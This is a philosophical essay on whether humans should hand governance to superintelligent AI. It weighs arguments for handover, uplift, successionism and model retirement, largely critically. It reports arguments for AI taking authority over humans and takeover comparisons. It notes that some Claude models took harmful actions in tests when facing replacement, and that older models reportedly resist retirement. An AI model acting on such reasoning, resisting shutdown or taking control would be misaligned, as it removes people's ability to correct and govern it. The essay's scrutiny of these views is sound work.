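In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow got humans to do whatever the ants want, as the ants understand it. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by humans who live this way. He asks whether anyone could usefully instruct an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and he takes no side on whether such an AI should be free. His story also works as a label swap, because it makes humans the more capable party.

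In the first memoir, a man who builds bridges for his ant colony drops his work to spear an anteater. He cares more about killing it than about his own safety, and finds this deeply satisfying. None of the humans has studied disease, so they carry on with their chores when the ants start dying in large numbers. In the second memoir, humans may act on their own initiative. They get the most satisfaction from killing an anteater right beside a colony, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and release them next to the ants.

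In the next three memoirs, the humans face restrictions that might prevent such schemes. One group may study in its free time but may act only as before. Another may only tell the ants what it has learned, and it can't explain an infectious fungus to them. A third may do only things that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away from the colony but can't make an antifungal. In the last two memoirs, humans have much more freedom in how they serve. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, although the ants don't know what a planet is. Eventually a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood physics. A junior engineer helps send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light because the Council thinks they would like that.

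Most readers will find these lives a terrible waste because the ants have taken up humanity's whole future without asking. Serving less capable creatures need not be a waste. Parents look after babies, nurses look after people with advanced dementia, and many of them think it is the best thing they do. But a nurse also has evenings, friends and opinions, and she can resign. Conitzer warns that our special concern for humans may mislead us here, since the humans in the story stand in for AI. A humanist could use this warning to argue that machines, unlike us, need not want a life of their own.

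### Servants who want to serve

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making robots that enjoy serving people, since they would spend their lives doing what they most want. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. They imagine a conscious probe whose makers designed it to fly happily into the Sun, and they think a mind with the same moral standing as a human should be able to value its own life and come to want something other than what it was designed to want.

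A desire isn't suspect just because something outside us caused it. Evolution made most parents love their children, and few parents feel enslaved when they learn this. But suppose a couple genetically engineer their daughter to want only to clean their house. She is cheerful, and it would be cruel to stop her from cleaning. Most people would still think her parents had done something awful by leaving her nothing else to care about. A developer who makes a conscious machine that wants only to serve has to explain why the machine's case is different.

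The same defence would work for machines that kept humans. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, quotes Musk's long-held view that superintelligence will make the human race "like pet Labradors". People bred Labradors to enjoy fetching things for them. If a servant's contentment were enough to justify designing it to be content, humanists would have no grounds to object to a superintelligence that bred humans to love being pets, yet nearly all of them would object. They can therefore keep demanding that AI remain a tool only if they accept that, once machines have interests, their makers must leave them able to learn where their wants came from and to change them, at which point "tool" no longer describes the machines very well.

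Conitzer's last memoir raises a different problem for the masters, the ants, who can't check the Council's conclusions or even follow them. He observes that if the Council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, the decision would owe more to the humans' ideas about what is good for ants than to anything the ants wanted. The humans are supposed to serve the ants, but by deciding what the ants would want if they were cleverer, they would in effect be governing them.

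### The case for handover

Some writers would prefer to let AI govern openly. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should make most high-stakes decisions because it could be more virtuous, more competent and faster than humans. According to the post, developers can aim directly at making AI virtuous, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue. A superintelligence would also be better at hard practical problems, such as dividing up space without wasting most of it on competition, and it could keep up with technology that changed too quickly for humans to follow.

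The proposal is to obey a future AI, not today's chatbots, and only after people have strong evidence that it isn't scheming. The AI should also be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise its values, stable in what it wants, and practised at smaller jobs such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog insists on the willingness to revise because every past society made serious moral errors, and an AI that locked in today's values would preserve ours.

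In the best future, on this view, AIs discover the true moral values and act on them. If there are none, they follow a compromise between reasonable theories, weighted by how many people would accept each one after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best future, and that a future guided by neither would have less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise. Keeping humans in charge would then lose more than 99 percent of the possible value. These guesses assume that most of the value lies in creating vast numbers of happy digital minds, so someone who sees no loss in not creating them has much less reason to give up control.

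Bentham's Bulldog thinks it isn't enough for humans to consult a wise AI while keeping the final say, and compares this to giving a complete amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But in chess, everyone agrees on the aim. Carlsen knows better than the amateur how to win, but he has no special knowledge of whether the amateur should spend the afternoon playing chess.

One objection is that handover would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control would probably disenfranchise far more beings, because almost everyone in the future is likely to be digital. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights and let them become the majority. This proposal appeals to a principle of equal votes, so it passes the label swap, though Shulman and Bostrom's rule against winning elections with clones would limit it. It also differs from rule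 by the wise. A trillion ordinary digital minds might vote foolishly, and a few reflective AIs that governed on their behalf would leave almost all of them as powerless as the humans.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes giving humans unfettered control of the solar system while AIs decide about the rest of the universe. That would reassure many people, but it fits poorly with the argument from moral error. If humans are too careless about animals and digital minds to have power over distant galaxies, then animals and digital minds in the solar system are at risk too. Bentham's Bulldog admits this problem in a footnote and accepts it for the sake of the deal.

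### The dispute of late 2026

In October 2026 Scott Alexander defended handover on Astral Codex Ten in *Against Against Handover*. According to Teslo, Alexander describes several versions and seems to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure enough of its benevolence.

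She also met a less enthusiastic supporter, who builds AI at a big company. He told her that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option once it arrived. He thought it was at least better than everyone dying. That may be true, but a prisoner can prefer a kind jailer to a firing squad without deserving prison, and preferring handover to death doesn't show that handover is justified either.

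Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover, but every alternative he has seen for a world that already has superintelligent AI looks worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, hopes to keep humans in charge by using well-behaved AIs to stay ahead of the others. Mowshowitz points out that this requires a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose. The only plan Mowshowitz prefers to handover is not to build superintelligent AI, much as Agar advised against creating post-persons. Mowshowitz can consistently hold that handover might be the best choice left once superintelligent AI exists, and that nobody should put us in that position.

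In November, two heads of AI companies, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, spoke out against handing society over to AI. On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are demonstrably safer, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to humans. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

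Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said he would reject autocracy even if it made decisions faster. He also distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

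Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his previous remarks. The blogger Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it's reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. He also thought it uncharitable to treat any transfer of decisions as a surrender, since he himself lets an AI make decisions whenever it writes code for him.

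Amodei's distinction is useful, whatever he privately believes. A driverless car takes its passengers where they have decided to go, and its better driving is no reason to let it choose the destination. But governments do much of their work through tasks such as writing budgets and inspecting factories, and if machines did nearly all of them, elected officials might have little left to decide. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. A reader commenting on the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly argues that institutions can formally survive after the people in them have lost the skill to take back control. Someone who rejects government by AI therefore also has to reject some delegation that looks sensible, or keep enough people in practice to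 reverse it.

### Governing others for their own good

The case for handover relies on the general principle that *x may govern y when x is much wiser than y and governs well*. Humans have often applied this principle to each other. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, never just for their own good. He made an exception for children and for peoples he called barbarians. He considered despotism over these peoples legitimate, "provided the end be their improvement" and provided it worked. Until they could improve through free and equal discussion, he thought, the best they could do was obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they were lucky enough to find one. Mill had recently retired after 35 years with the East India Company, which had governed much of India, so he was also defending his former employer.

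The idea persisted after the First World War, when the League of Nations gave Britain, France and other powers mandates over former German and Ottoman territories. The League's covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their development a sacred trust. The ruling powers could easily conclude that the inhabitants weren't ready to govern themselves. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

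In the label swap, humans are the barbarians. Bentham's Bulldog and Alexander could reply that colonial officials were neither wise nor kind, whereas the AI they have in mind would be both. That reply separates two objections that people usually make together, one to bad rulers and the other to being ruled at all. Most of what we know about empires supports the first, since conquerors took land and taxes and their claims of superiority were false. If bad rulers were the only problem, a truly superior and unselfish ruler would be welcome.

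Suppose that people who govern themselves achieve a value of 50 on some scale, that a good ruler would achieve 90 for them, and that a bad one would leave them with 0. Anyone who cares only about results should accept a ruler with at least a 56 percent chance of being good. If being ruled is itself a loss of 20, the chance has to be 78 percent, and if the loss is more than 40, no ruler is good enough. It matters a lot whether people can dismiss the ruler. If they can get rid of a bad one soon enough to be left with 40, the two percentages fall to 20 and 60. (Someone who regards self-government as a right won't put a number on losing it.)

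Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines under American rule, said that he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He added a practical reason: Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. His objection to rulers whom nobody can remove also applies to human dictators, so it isn't a prejudice against machines.

Mill supplied a stronger objection himself. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a perfect despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive people. He thought that the people's minds and even their moral capacities would shrink, because nobody works hard at a question when his answer makes no difference. Zhou (2026) gives a small present-day example in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. A friend of his got an AI to set a world record at optimising a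 run through *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. Zhou had the same feeling about this as he did when he read Alexander's proposed request to a godlike AI. No one oppressed the friend, but a civilisation whose people receive all their achievements this way has lost something, even if every achievement is real.

Mill's exception for barbarians doesn't support a permanent handover, because he allowed despotism only to prepare people to do without it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we don't let children vote. Children grow up, though, so their exclusion is temporary. A superintelligence might say that humans can never take part in free and equal discussion with it. The plausibility of that claim depends on how far its abilities exceed ours. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will surpass us only modestly, so that people could still follow its reasons with a lot of effort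 and help. He finds this uncertain, and thinks quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can grasp. But Mill required only that people be able to *improve* through discussion, so anyone who can learn from an argument meets his requirement, even if the other speaker is far cleverer.

Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that voting is valuable only for its results, and notes that nobody wants a popular vote on cancer treatments. On that view, if there were a hundred people whom everyone could verify to be exceptionally wise and virtuous, they should govern the rest of us without elections. A few philosophers since Plato have welcomed this conclusion. A defender of handover who accepts it passes the label swap. Otherwise, they must explain why the hundred should need our votes when the machine should not.

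Another argument for handover isn't paternalistic. Using Nick Bostrom's rough estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, Bentham's Bulldog reckons that billions of beings could benefit for every human who loses a say. The argument requires only that humans would neglect other beings, not that they can't run their own lives. That could justify a lot of interference, but not government. Officials who rescue a beaten dog don't take charge of its owner's savings. Others could stop humans from mistreating digital minds, just as humans could stop machines that did the same. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore an AI that told them to take digital minds or wild animals seriously, which makes it odd to expect them to accept its rule.

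Voters might nevertheless choose a handover freely. Connor Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it, and he adds that it is extremely unpopular with the public. Even a majority would have trouble consenting for everyone else and for people not yet born. Mill thought a man couldn't validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include being "free not to be free". A vote that ends all voting is hard to distinguish from such a sale. Bentham's Bulldog says an early handover should ideally be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. A trial period that humans could actually reverse would meet much of the objection, as long as they still knew how to govern when it ended.

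### Takeover by a human or by an AI

Another label swap changes only who holds the power. Suppose one man takes over the world with an army of obedient machines and promises to rule as wisely as the AI Alexander imagines. Hardly anyone would find the promise reassuring. People who would trust an AI with absolute power but not this man, or the man but not the AI, need to name a relevant difference.

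Several differences between a human dictator and an AI ruler might matter. A human dictator dies, and his system often dies with him, while an AI could rule indefinitely. Human tyrants have also depended on soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order. A human ruler has probably felt love and pity, which is weak evidence that he'll care about his subjects, though he has probably also felt spite. None of these differences follows simply from being human. If medicine kept the dictator alive forever and machines did all his soldiers' work, he would be as hard to remove as any AI. Mills reports that Amodei has said fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. Such weapons would remove one of the oldest protections against a coup.

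Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that today's models already behave better than most people, whereas people who grab power tend to be unusually selfish. Greenblatt thinks that an AI's takeover would itself be evidence that something had gone wrong in its training. By the same reasoning, a human's takeover would be evidence about his character. Comparing an average human with a treacherous AI, or the reverse, therefore unfairly favors the average one.

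The comparison is awkward for humanists who want AI to be a perfectly obedient tool, because such a tool will help whoever controls it to take over. Most people hope that soldiers would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, and they have the same reason to want any machines that replace those soldiers to refuse. But a machine that can refuse a tyrant has begun to judge the people it serves. A humanist may still think such a machine is worth having, but he then wants something more like a conscientious official than a tool.

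Defenders of handover must also worry about human takeover, because an AI that governs everyone might secretly obey the company that made it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing over power only if AIs from several rival companies agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. This would protect people from a single ambitious company, but it would not help much if all the companies had similar ambitions or their models had picked up the same faults from similar training.

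### Uplift of animals and humans

Mill's tutelage was supposed to end when the pupils caught up. Humans could never catch up with a superintelligence by studying, but it might be able to change them until they did. According to Mills, Musk has backed one version of this, technology that would join the human brain to a computer. Writers have mostly discussed such changes in animals, under the name "uplift".

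The word "uplift" comes from David Brin's novels, which began with *Sundiver* (1980). In Brin's galaxy, nearly every intelligent species was made intelligent by an older patron species and owes it up to 100,000 years of service. Humans have no known patron, and have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins. They treat these clients better than galactic custom requires, but in *The Uplift War* (1987) a chimpanzee's right to have children still depends on the colour of a card issued by the uplift authorities. Brin's patrons raise their clients while also ruling and benefiting from them, and a patron who decides when its clients are ready for freedom is much like a power with a League of Nations mandate.

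George Dvorsky argued for uplift in *All Together Now* (2008). He thinks it would be wrong to keep enhancement for ourselves and leave other animals to the hardships of nature once we could bring them into our society. Sarah Chan's *Should we enhance animals?* (2009) concludes more cautiously that if we can have a moral obligation to enhance humans, we can have one to enhance animals too. Her conditional easily passes the label swap, but it leaves open what counts as an enhancement. Making a chimpanzee resistant to disease helps it live the life it already has, while giving it language and a sense of its own mortality might not benefit it.

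Michael Hauskeller, in *How to Become a Post-Dog* (2017), criticises transhumanists for treating an animal's life as a deficient version of ours, as if a dog were a person who had failed to learn to read. Uplifting animals also faces practical objections. Researchers would presumably harm many animals before they succeeded, and the first chimpanzee able to hold a conversation would have nobody of its own kind to talk to.

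Suppose an AI proposes to do to us what Dvorsky would do to chimpanzees. It will alter all human embryos so that the next generation can think as it does, and it won't ask permission, because it thinks no present human understands the offer well enough to accept or refuse. It adds that the altered humans will be grateful. Most advocates of uplift would want a say. They could answer that we can give or refuse consent and chimpanzees can't, which is a relevant difference as long as they set a fixed threshold. A being that can understand that someone wants to change it, and can say no, is entitled to refuse, even if it doesn't understand everything it would be missing. Patients refuse surgery on those terms. Without such a threshold, advocates of uplift have to let the AI proceed. The altered humans' gratitude wouldn't help the AI's case, just as our own gratitude doesn't show that the ancient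 Greeks should have welcomed us.

The threshold doesn't settle what we may do to those below it. Parents make decisions for their babies, and if doctors could give a child with a severe cognitive disability the abilities of her classmates, many parents would agree. A defender of uplift can reasonably ask why we should refuse the same to a chimpanzee with similar abilities. The best answer seems to be that the child would join a family and a school where others already have those abilities. If so, the objection to uplifting chimpanzees depends on their having no such place, and somebody could eventually make one. The same objection would apply to an AI that raised a few human children to its own level and left them without companions.

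Uplift also has to benefit the individual who undergoes it. Most proposals would work by altering embryos or by breeding, which wouldn't benefit animals already alive. If the alteration changes which animals are born, it doesn't benefit those that would otherwise have been born either, because they never exist. The philosopher Clare Palmer raised this difficulty in 2011 about proposals to engineer farm animals that suffer less. An uplift programme that covered every chimpanzee embryo would then amount to non-replacement, with cleverer animals succeeding today's chimpanzees, and its defenders would need an argument like Shiller's about better lives.

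Altering an adult avoids that problem but raises another. A woman who slowly gains a better memory and a quicker mind is still there to enjoy them. If a machine rebuilds her mind overnight, and what wakes up finds her marriage, her jokes and her life's work about as interesting as we find an ant's activities, it is doubtful that she has gained anything. A gradual change can end in the same place, but she can stop it when she no longer likes where it is leading, so she has less reason to fear it.

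Uplift might displace humanity even if everyone survived it. Williams's everyday concept of a human being, which could extend to neighbours made of silicon, could probably include people with much better minds who still lived among us and cared about the same things. It might not include minds that no longer did either, and in that case humanity would have been displaced. People who chose uplift freely would have little to complain about. But some would decline, as some people decline every new technology. The uplifted would then surpass them by as much as the machines once surpassed everyone, and those who had declined would need protection from the uplifted, including their own grandchildren.

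## Whether a mind that is no longer useful loses its claims

People who turned down uplift could keep their homes and their votes and still find that nobody needed them for anything. Many people expect this to happen to all of humanity once machines can do its work. Some add that a species with nothing left to do has served its purpose and can leave the future to its successors.

A mind is obsolete for a task when whoever wants the task done would rather use something else. Typesetters became obsolete for making up newspaper pages in the 1970s and 1980s, but their families still valued them. The claim that humans will be obsolete is incomplete unless the person making it says for what task and to whom.

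The philosopher Shannon Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman merely because it solved problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) adds that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI. Machines can do far more now than when she wrote, so a defence of humanity based on what they can't do gets weaker every year. Her question is still a good one, because there might be more to a person than solving problems, even if machines solved all of them better.

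The step from "no longer needed" to "may be set aside" is ambiguous, because "set aside" can mean either to stop using something or to override its claims. An employer who no longer needs a typist may stop using her, which ends her claim to a wage, but he may not take her house. The two meanings make no difference for a typewriter, since it never had any claims. To reach the same result for a mind with interests, we need the principle that *x may displace y when nobody needs y any longer*, which is plausible only if *y*'s claims came from its usefulness.

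### The bootloader claim

In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By April 2025 he thought they increasingly appeared to be. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), his October 2026 post about spreading superintelligence to the stars recast this warning as a possible success.

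Ginevra Davis had already defended the idea at length in Arena's *The Silicon Man*. She argues that digital minds would have enormous advantages because they could copy and edit themselves, but that they can't arise by chance. Carbon compounds can form living things without anyone's help, whereas a computer chip needs trillions of atoms in exact rows. Carbon-based minds therefore had to come first and build the others. Davis concludes that building superintelligence may be the purpose of our species, in the sense that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's curved beak. Nobody designed the beak, but finches have it because of nuts and mostly use it to crack them.

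Building superintelligence is not the purpose of humans in the way that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's beak. Finches have curved beaks because earlier finches with such beaks cracked more nuts and left more young. No earlier humans left more children by building superintelligence, and natural selection can't favour a trait for effects it has not yet had, so superintelligence doesn't explain why humans exist. It may still be the largest effect they ever have, but the size of an effect doesn't make it a purpose. A traveller whose cough starts an epidemic does not exist in order to cough, even though she may never do anything with greater consequences.

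Davis agrees with Nozick that hardly anyone would accept that the meaning of life is to be food for the aliens who bred us. She thinks building superintelligence is a better candidate because it is grand and also personal, since the machines learn from nearly everything people have written down. That might make the role easier to accept, but it doesn't affect what anyone may do to us. If the aliens had bred us to compose hymns instead, it would still be wrong for them to eat us once they had all the hymns they wanted.

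Davis never argues that human claims lapse when the machines start running, and her examples suggest the opposite. She compares humanity to the immigrants who came through Ellis Island to give their children a better life, and getting jobs gave those children no right to turn their parents out of the house. She also explains that a bootloader isn't necessarily deleted after it has done its work.

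She has an argument that might make the loss of humanity seem bearable. If nothing matters, building superintelligence does no harm, and if something does matter, minds much greater than ours are better placed to find it. This leaves out that the people already here may be part of what matters. A superintelligence that had replaced them might then discover what matters and learn that it had destroyed some of it.

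Musk rejected the idea that humans should step aside when an interviewer asked him about the bootloader in December 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, so humans need to stay on as a backstop. This defence still depends on humans being useful to machines, and it would lapse if the machines ran for a thousand years without a fault. He gave a better answer, which doesn't depend on that usefulness, when the interviewer asked what meaning human life would have if machines solved every problem of survival. He said that people will find out when they get there, but they can't if something eliminates them first.

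### People whom nobody employs

The label swap is easy here because every human society includes people whose work nobody needs. When a bus driver retires, she gives up her route but keeps her savings, her vote and her claim to medical treatment, and in many countries she gains a pension. If a driverless bus takes over the route a year before she would have retired, she may lose a year's wages, but nobody thinks she loses the rest.

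A defender of the principle could say that the driver earned her pension through past work, and that humanity could likewise claim a pension from the machines it had built. But this still bases claims on usefulness, and some people with severe disabilities have never been able to work. On the revised principle they have earned nothing, so others may set them aside. The Nazi government murdered disabled people partly on the ground that they were a burden, and few people today would defend a principle that permits this. Anyone who grants that people who have never been able to work have full claims has given up the idea that claims come from usefulness, so nearly all the principle's possible defenders would have to abandon it.

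Some claims last only as long as their holder performs a function. A ship's captain may give orders because somebody has to run the ship, and she loses that authority when another captain relieves her. If people had a say in government only because they governed well, better governors could replace them. Most objections to handover rest on there being other reasons for people to have a say.

Being useless can also be miserable. Teslo finds almost no satisfying answer to how people will stay useful to one another once machines have permanently displaced human labour. A person can lose much of what makes her life good in this way and still keep all her claims on others.

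### Retired AI models

AI companies regularly withdraw models because they have built better ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It interviews each model it withdraws and records any preferences the model expresses about later models, but it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic responded to both requests.

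Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the model has a newsletter because it expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's first commitments steps beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Other companies may keep their old models without promising to. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that retired models are almost never deleted completely and that some keep running behind the scenes. A model with downloadable weights is hard to retire at all, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

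Suppose a machine government offered humans the basic terms Anthropic offers its retired models. It would interview us and record our wishes, without promising to act on them. It would then stop keeping us alive, but would store our genomes and brain scans for as long as the government lasted. It would explain that the cost of keeping humans alive rises roughly in proportion to their number, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not keeping every model available. Most people would think the interview did little to make up for their deaths.

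The cases differ in what storage takes away. A company can restart a stored model exactly as it was, and the model had no life between conversations for storage to interrupt. A human who could be restarted the same way would have less to complain about than one who died, but he would still miss seeing his children grow up.

Doubt about whether models have interests makes a bigger difference. Anthropic says it remains uncertain about their moral status and describes its measures partly as precautions. The measures also serve its own safety, since some Claude models in tests took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Musk seems less doubtful. Torres quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that Musk has suggested AI models are moral patients.

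Whether someone who retires models at will can consistently object to machines shutting down humans therefore depends on his reason for retiring them. If he thinks a company may shut down a model because the model probably has no interests, he can object, as long as he would let new evidence about models change his mind. If he thinks the company may do it simply because a better model has arrived, he can't consistently object to being replaced by a mind better than his.

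Asking the models does not settle whether retirement harms them. Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training may be a simpler explanation, since Anthropic says that addressing such aversion partly involves training models to take a more positive view. Either way, a model's calm is weak evidence that retirement does not harm it.

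### Each successor as the next one's bootloader

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace and hoped that its "spark" would "light the way for future models". This is the bootloader claim with an AI model in place of humanity.

Any successor would be in the same position. Davis expects a digital mind to design a slightly smarter one, which designs another, and so on. If a mind loses its claims by finishing its job, every mind in the series except the last loses its place in turn, just as it would if smarter minds could displace less smart ones. Davis calls humans "at best, a mid-point" on a spectrum of goodness that could extend much higher, and the same is true of every mind below the top.

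If only useful minds have claims, the last mind in the series has none either, because it has nobody to be useful to. All the others have then worked for a being that doesn't count. To avoid this, a defender of the principle has to say that the last mind matters for its own sake. But if one mind can matter without being useful, others can too. The defender could reply that only the greatest mind matters in this way, but then her argument is about superiority rather than usefulness.

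### The forecast that humans will lose influence

People may lose the means to enforce their claims. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without any machine seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep in the others. For example, companies that employ hardly anyone can still lobby a government, and a government funded by taxes on those companies has less reason to listen to voters.

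Suppose a machine can do a clerk's work for two dollars a day. No employer has much reason to pay a clerk more than that, even if she is as good at the job as ever. If food and rent cost her thirty dollars a day, she has to live on what she owns or on what others give her.

Most pensioners don't work, yet many governments treat them well. This is good evidence that people keep their claims after they stop being useful, but it gives little reason to think machines would honour those claims. Pensioners vote, own a great deal and have children who love them. Nearly all the taxpayers who support them also expect to be old one day, whereas no machine expects to become human.

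The forecast can be true even if the moral claim is false. Kulveit defends the forecast but rejects the moral claim. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous. Someone who accepts his forecast has a reason to secure people's claims while those people still have influence, for instance through income and votes that don't depend on a job.

### Why people might want to believe in succession

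In his essay on successionism, Kulveit asks why the view might spread, setting aside whether it is true. He starts from the idea that people find conflicts among their beliefs painful, so an idea that removes such a conflict has an advantage whether or not it is correct. Besides the builders' unease about the dangers of their work, he finds four sources of tension around AI. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and the thought of a catastrophe is hard to bear. People also like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that technical progress usually makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions at once by presenting the end of humanity as progress.

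He expects the tension to be greatest among people closest to advanced AI. Even if successionism turned out to be most common among them, the reason may be that people who already admire machines are more likely to work on them. The essay illustrates its explanation with quotations from successionists and others, which make it plausible but don't establish it.

One commenter objected that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the belief that AI will bring doom. Humanism also relieves tensions, by letting people see themselves as defenders of humanity against a few reckless companies and expect their children to inherit the world. It also spares them some guilt about slaughterhouses if being human is what counts. Even the modest view that nobody loses their claims by becoming useless comforts anyone whose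 job a machine is about to take.

These comforts don't make a belief false, but they weaken the evidence that people's belief in it provides. If AI developers would favour succession whether or not it was right, we learn little from the fact that some do. The same applies to most people's confidence that humanity ought to continue. But an argument that anyone can check doesn't depend on its author's motives. Shiller's case for replacement is only as strong as its premises, however he felt when he wrote it, and the bus driver keeps her vote even if we find that comforting.

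## What impartiality requires

Successionists and humanists accuse each other of bias, and each says an impartial person would agree with them. Both can say so because people use "impartial" for at least three different demands.

*Equal weight* means an interest counts the same whoever has it. If a human and a machine suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. Singer relies on this requirement when he criticises speciesism. Shulman and Bostrom apply a similar idea to moral status in two rules. Beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same status even if they are made of different materials (the first rule) or came into existence in different ways (the second).

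*Equal permissions* means that whatever one party may do, the other may do in the same circumstances. At a school sports day, for example, each parent may cheer for their own child as long as the other parents may do the same. No parent has to care equally about every runner.

*Neutral judgement* means judging from no party's standpoint. For example, a teacher at the finishing line with no child of their own in the race just says who came first. Sidgwick called the moral equivalent "the point of view of the universe".

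The arguments about displacement depend on different demands from this list. Musk's remark about teams depends only on equal permissions. Faggella's hope that AI will carry the flame of consciousness further depends on neutral judgement, because he ranks whole futures without regard to who is asking. The argument from superior intelligence is incompatible with equal weight, because it gives the same pain more importance in a higher being. Its defenders therefore need some neutral standpoint from which to say who is higher.

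The argument from better lives starts from equal weight, but it also depends on the assumptions that we should add interests up and that we should count beings who don't exist yet. Equal weight doesn't imply either assumption. Someone who gives every claimant the same chance in a lottery, for example, treats equal interests equally without adding them up.

### The ideal observer

Philosophers have tried to make neutral judgement more precise by imagining a perfect judge. *The Human Prejudice* quotes Roderick Firth's 1952 description of such a judge as "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". On theories of this kind, one outcome is better than another if the judge would prefer it. Many utilitarians make him benevolent instead of dispassionate. In the simplest version, he takes on all the suffering in the world, whoever feels it, and wants as little of it as possible.

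Williams suspects that this observer is a slimmed-down God. His first objection is that there is no cosmic point of view for it to occupy. Almost everyone in the Renaissance thought that humans had a definite importance in the universe, whether as splendid beings, as Petrarch believed, or as wretchedly fallen ones, as Luther did. People who call humans insignificant specks also assume that humans have a definite importance, but they rate it lower. Bertrand Russell wrote about the vast and pitiless universe in this spirit, though his friend Frank Ramsey said he was less impressed by its size. Williams thinks it is a muddle to call human life cosmically insignificant, because there is no test of cosmic significance for it to fail.

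Some successionists seem to be confused in this way. Vox reports that Faggella invited his audience to stop tying morality to 23 chromosomes and "ask the cosmic questions". Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving. If there is no cosmic level, he was only describing his own feelings.

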